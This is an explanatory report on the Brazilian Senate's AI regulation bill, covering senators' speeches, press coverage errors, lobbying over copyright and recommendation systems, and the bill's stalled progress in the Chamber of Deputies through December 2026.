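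Pacheco said five senators had been on the speakers' list when Weverton closed the discussion. Izalci Lucas, Alessandro Vieira and Marcos Pontes now spoke, while Randolfe Rodrigues and Portinho did not respond when Pacheco called them. Izalci said the agreement had removed many of the passages that worried him, but copyright was still a problem. He said companies would have serious trouble updating their databases if they had to pay for works they had already used.

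Vieira, a senator for Sergipe from the centrist MDB, said the talk of fear and censorship had nothing to do with the approved text. Some colleagues, including Girão that afternoon, had accused the Supreme Court of taking over the work of Congress. Vieira replied that judges must decide the cases people bring to them, so the courts fill the gap when Congress fails to pass a law. He asked Pacheco to press the Chamber to act on PL 2628/2022, his bill to protect children online, and Pacheco promised to raise it with the Chamber's president.

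Pontes gave the most detailed criticism of the day, although he welcomed the bill's approval. He had chaired most of the CTIA's hearings. His main warnings were these:

- AI changes so quickly that fixed criteria in a law could soon be obsolete.
- Regulators should judge risk by both the probability and the impact of harm. If they classified harmless uses as high-risk, small firms and start-ups would suffer most, because large technology companies could simply operate in another country.
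- A single law covering every sector could conflict with the work of existing agencies, such as Anatel in telecommunications and Anvisa in health.
- Strict copyright rules could drive the training of AI systems abroad and leave Brazil with systems poorly suited to the country.

He suggested a compromise on copyright that the committee had discussed, in which authors would state whether AI developers could use their work for free or had to pay. Works that were free to use would then spread more widely.

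Pontes's first warning conflicts with one of Girão's. Pontes wanted a law that could keep up with the technology, which in practice means letting regulators revise the list of high-risk uses without waiting for Congress. Girão objected to giving regulators that kind of power.

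## Press coverage and the bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Brazilian journalists wrote a good deal about the bargaining behind the vote, and Congresso em Foco also followed the artists' campaign. Brasil de Fato opened its report on the committee vote with the agreement between government and opposition and their dispute over information integrity. An earlier Brasil de Fato commentary on the text of 28 November accused the government of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global reference. Ten days before Gomes read out that text, Lula had told the G20 leaders that the world needed AI governance to reduce the risks.

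The day after the vote, the Brazilian news site Núcleo published a long report on lobbying, available in English as the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). Núcleo identified three main disputes: information integrity, high-risk systems and copyright.

Coverage abroad appears to have been thin, and specialists wrote much of it. The law firm Covington described the bill as modelled on the European Union's AI Act and as a priority for both Lula and the leaders of Congress. In *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), published the day before the vote, the firm also predicted that the Chamber would change the text further. Three weeks later, BrazilCham, a chamber of commerce for trade between Brazil and the United States, summarised the bill for businesses in *Regulatory framework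 for artificial intelligence passes in Brazil’s Senate* (2025).

### Errors in the coverage

BrazilCham's headline accurately named the Senate. The Chamber had not yet received the bill, so any headline announcing that Brazil had approved an AI law was wrong.

Some accounts also got the vote wrong. As late as May 2026, the São Paulo business paper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported that the Senate had approved the bill unanimously. The Senado Federal's official log lists four senators as opposed. A count of three is also wrong but understandable, because Malta added his name only after the vote.

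The amendments lapsed when the Senate adopted the substitute text, and Pacheco postponed the vote once and later refused Girão's request to postpone it again. Núcleo incorrectly reported that Pacheco had rejected all the amendments and all attempts to postpone the vote.

Covington counts 85 amendments incorporated by the committee, but Gomes accepted more than two-thirds of them only in part. The log lists 27 that he accepted in full and 58 that he accepted in part, and number 183 is on both lists. Some of the partial concessions were small. For example, Gomes "partly accepted" Marcos Rogério's proposal to remove copyright from the bill but kept the copyright rules.

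### Artists and the technology industry

Musicians' organisations celebrated the vote. *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* (2024), published by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, reported that a delegation from the Brazilian composers' union UBC had met Pacheco, Gomes and Randolfe Rodrigues that day. The singer Marina Sena told a press conference that nobody there was fighting AI, but that companies making billions from it should pay for the work they mined. Marisa Monte said the Senate had put Brazil at the forefront of the global debate, and that much work remained in the Chamber.

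CISAC listed three factors that would affect payment: the size of the AI company, how often it used protected material, and how far its output could compete with human creators. It acknowledged that the bill did not explain how to measure the harm from that competition, or how the future regulator would mediate between large technology companies and individual artists. UBC had a direct interest in the outcome because creators could license their works through collective management organisations such as UBC.

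CISAC said developers would have to disclose which protected works they had used. The bill requires only a summary, which Girão had also overlooked, so both supporters and opponents overstated the duty. CISAC also said the approved text was the one the committee had passed, but the wording on the SIA had changed.

The software association ABES and other business groups warned that the copyright requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible", according to Núcleo. In a later article, The Rio Times called the payment rule stricter than those of the European Union, Japan and the United States, and reported critics' fears that it would drive development abroad. That risk is real for a company that can train its models in another country. But the business groups were guessing when they said development could become unfeasible, because the bill sets no price and nobody could yet calculate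 what compliance would cost.

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) objected more to the high-risk rules. It wanted the law to contain a closed list of dangerous uses, so that companies would know their duties in advance. Lula's government wanted regulators to be able to add uses as the technology changed, but its own development and industry ministry argued that Brazil needed more legal certainty to attract investment. Gomes kept the open list, and the ministry told Núcleo that he had not fully accepted the CNI's proposals. Industry therefore lost on an issue that mattered to many kinds of company, although the owners of social networks got the exemption they needed most.

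### Did lobbying remove recommendation systems from the high-risk list?

The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) blamed "pressure from technology companies and far-right parties" for the removal of systems that moderate and recommend online content, including the algorithms that YouTube, TikTok and Meta use to choose what people see. RSF said the change took these systems out of the law altogether and left the problem to possible future legislation.

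RSF somewhat overstated the legal effect. A recommendation system is still an AI system under the bill, so the prohibitions and the basic rights of affected people could apply to it. The companies would avoid the heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as the impact assessment. RSF's point about future legislation was better supported, because art. 77 leaves online content to specific laws, and Congress had not passed the best-known proposal for such a law, the "Fake News Bill" (PL 2630/2020).

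People in and around the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. The public record shows which senators asked for the removal, but not who wrote their amendments. The companies had opposed the Fake News Bill openly, but on the AI bill they worked through associations, law firms and lobbyists. When Núcleo asked who had visited the Senate during the committee's last meetings, from 3 to 5 December, the Senate's security department refused to release the names, citing data protection law. According to Núcleo, the Chamber answers similar requests.

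The senators also had their own reason, which was fear of censorship. Bia Barbosa, who leads RSF's advocacy in Latin America, replied that information integrity meant making systems more reliable, not forcing platforms to moderate individual posts. That addresses the senators' fear only if regulators and judges interpret the term as she does. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who supported the bill, conceded to Núcleo that specialists did not all understand the term the same way.

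The opposition's complaint about vague wording was fair, even if the companies encouraged it for commercial reasons. A narrower definition would also have addressed it. RSF's criticism is strongest here, because removing the whole category also freed the platforms from duties that had little to do with speech, such as testing their systems for discrimination.

### The special committee of 2025

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, 97 days after the vote. The summer recess caused part of the delay. On 6 May the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta of the Republicanos party, announced a special committee to examine the bill in place of several permanent committees. According to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* (2025), such a committee normally has 40 floor sessions to finish, and the Chamber can extend the period.

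Luísa Canziani, of Pacheco's Social Democratic Party, became chair. She had been the rapporteur of PL 21/2020, the Chamber's own AI bill. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Brazil in 2025* (2025) noted that the debate on that bill lasted from April 2020 to September 2021 and criticized the Senate for having "summarily discarded" the result.

The rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy for Paraíba, Motta's home state. He belonged to the Progressistas, the party of Esperidião Amin, who had held out longest in the Senate. Under the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the committee would hold hearings from June to September, then debate and vote on Ribeiro's report once he had written it. Gomes had told senators to expect the bill back in the first half of 2025, but by the end of June the deputies had barely started their hearings.

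Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September. Its analysis of outside speakers starts with the second hearing, so the first was probably the committee's opening meeting. One hearing covered generative AI, copyright and information integrity, according to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript. The Chamber had reopened two of the disputes that the Senate's agreement had settled. The deputies who requested the hearing included Adriana Ventura of Novo, Girão's party, and Reginaldo Lopes of the Workers' Party. João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, was among the speakers.

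### The president's own bill on the SIA

Lula's bill of 8 December 2025 proposed a "National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence". The Senate's name for the SIA had not included "development". According to the IAB, the ANPD had become a regulatory agency by the time of Lula's bill.

The bill addressed Amin's objection more fully than Gomes's change of wording had, because the president had proposed the system. Brazil's Supreme Court has long held that a president's signature does not validate a bill that Congress had no right to initiate. A separate presidential bill therefore gives the SIA a safer legal basis. Amin's speech may not have prompted the government to act, since its own lawyers would have known the rule.

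The solution complicated the timetable because Congress now had to coordinate two bills. Passing only the Senate's bill would leave the SIA dependent on the authorisation that Gomes had written into the text, while passing only Lula's would give Brazil a system of AI regulators without the general rules they were supposed to enforce.

### The delays of 2026

In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios expected the main bill to return to the Chamber's agenda together with Lula's bill. The paper warned that a framework meant to give companies predictability could reduce it if deputies left the text unchanged.

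A vote seemed close in early June. *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (PB Agora, 2026) reported that Ribeiro argued for a "living law" for AI at a conference in Portugal. The phrase suggests a law that can adapt as the technology changes, which Pontes had also called for in the Senate. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main subjects for Congress that week.

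Two days later Motta postponed the vote. He said the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* states that Ribeiro had not finished his report. More than eight months had passed since the last hearing.

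Motta had a practical reason to seek an agreement first, since the Senate would have the last word on any amendments. If Ribeiro rewrote the copyright rules, for example, senators could restore them. An agreement in advance would avoid this, but would also give senators influence over the text before the Chamber voted.

Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that on 17 June Ribeiro asked Congress to give priority to a bill encouraging investment in data centres, but ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill. Viana had wanted such incentives in the Senate's text. Keeping them separate meant investors would not have to wait for an agreement on copyright, but it also left Ribeiro with less to offer companies that disliked the rest of the AI bill.

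By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. Although the delay left Brazil without a general AI law, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies still had to comply immediately with strict AI requirements from the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. In late August, during the campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur.

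### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill was still before the Chamber after the elections, and there is no sign that deputies had voted on it by 4 December 2026. On 1 October, Senado Notícias reported that the Chamber was discussing it together with 37 related proposals (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). On 5 November, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) also described the bill as being in the Chamber.

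Motta announced on 2 December that the Chamber would spend three weeks clearing pending votes before the recess on the 23rd. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) lists the 2027 budget among the main priorities. The Chamber also approved urgency for 16 bills that day, including one to tax data-centre services and another to give police access to platform users' data without a prior court order. A vote on the AI bill before the recess remained possible, but it would compete for time with the budget and these bills.

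On 3 December, the Chamber passed a separate bill on large technology companies, which is easy to confuse with the AI bill. The 3 December bill concerns competition in digital markets (Brasil de Fato, *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais*, 2026) and could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026). It now goes to the Senate.

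The deputies elected in October take office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber archives many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but not those from the Senate or Brazil's president, so the AI bill and Lula's bill on the SIA would remain pending. The special committee would be dissolved, because the Chamber's temporary committees end with the legislature. If the deputies do not vote on the AI bill before then, the Chamber's next president will have to decide whether to set up a new committee and whether to keep Ribeiro as rapporteur, if he is still a deputy.
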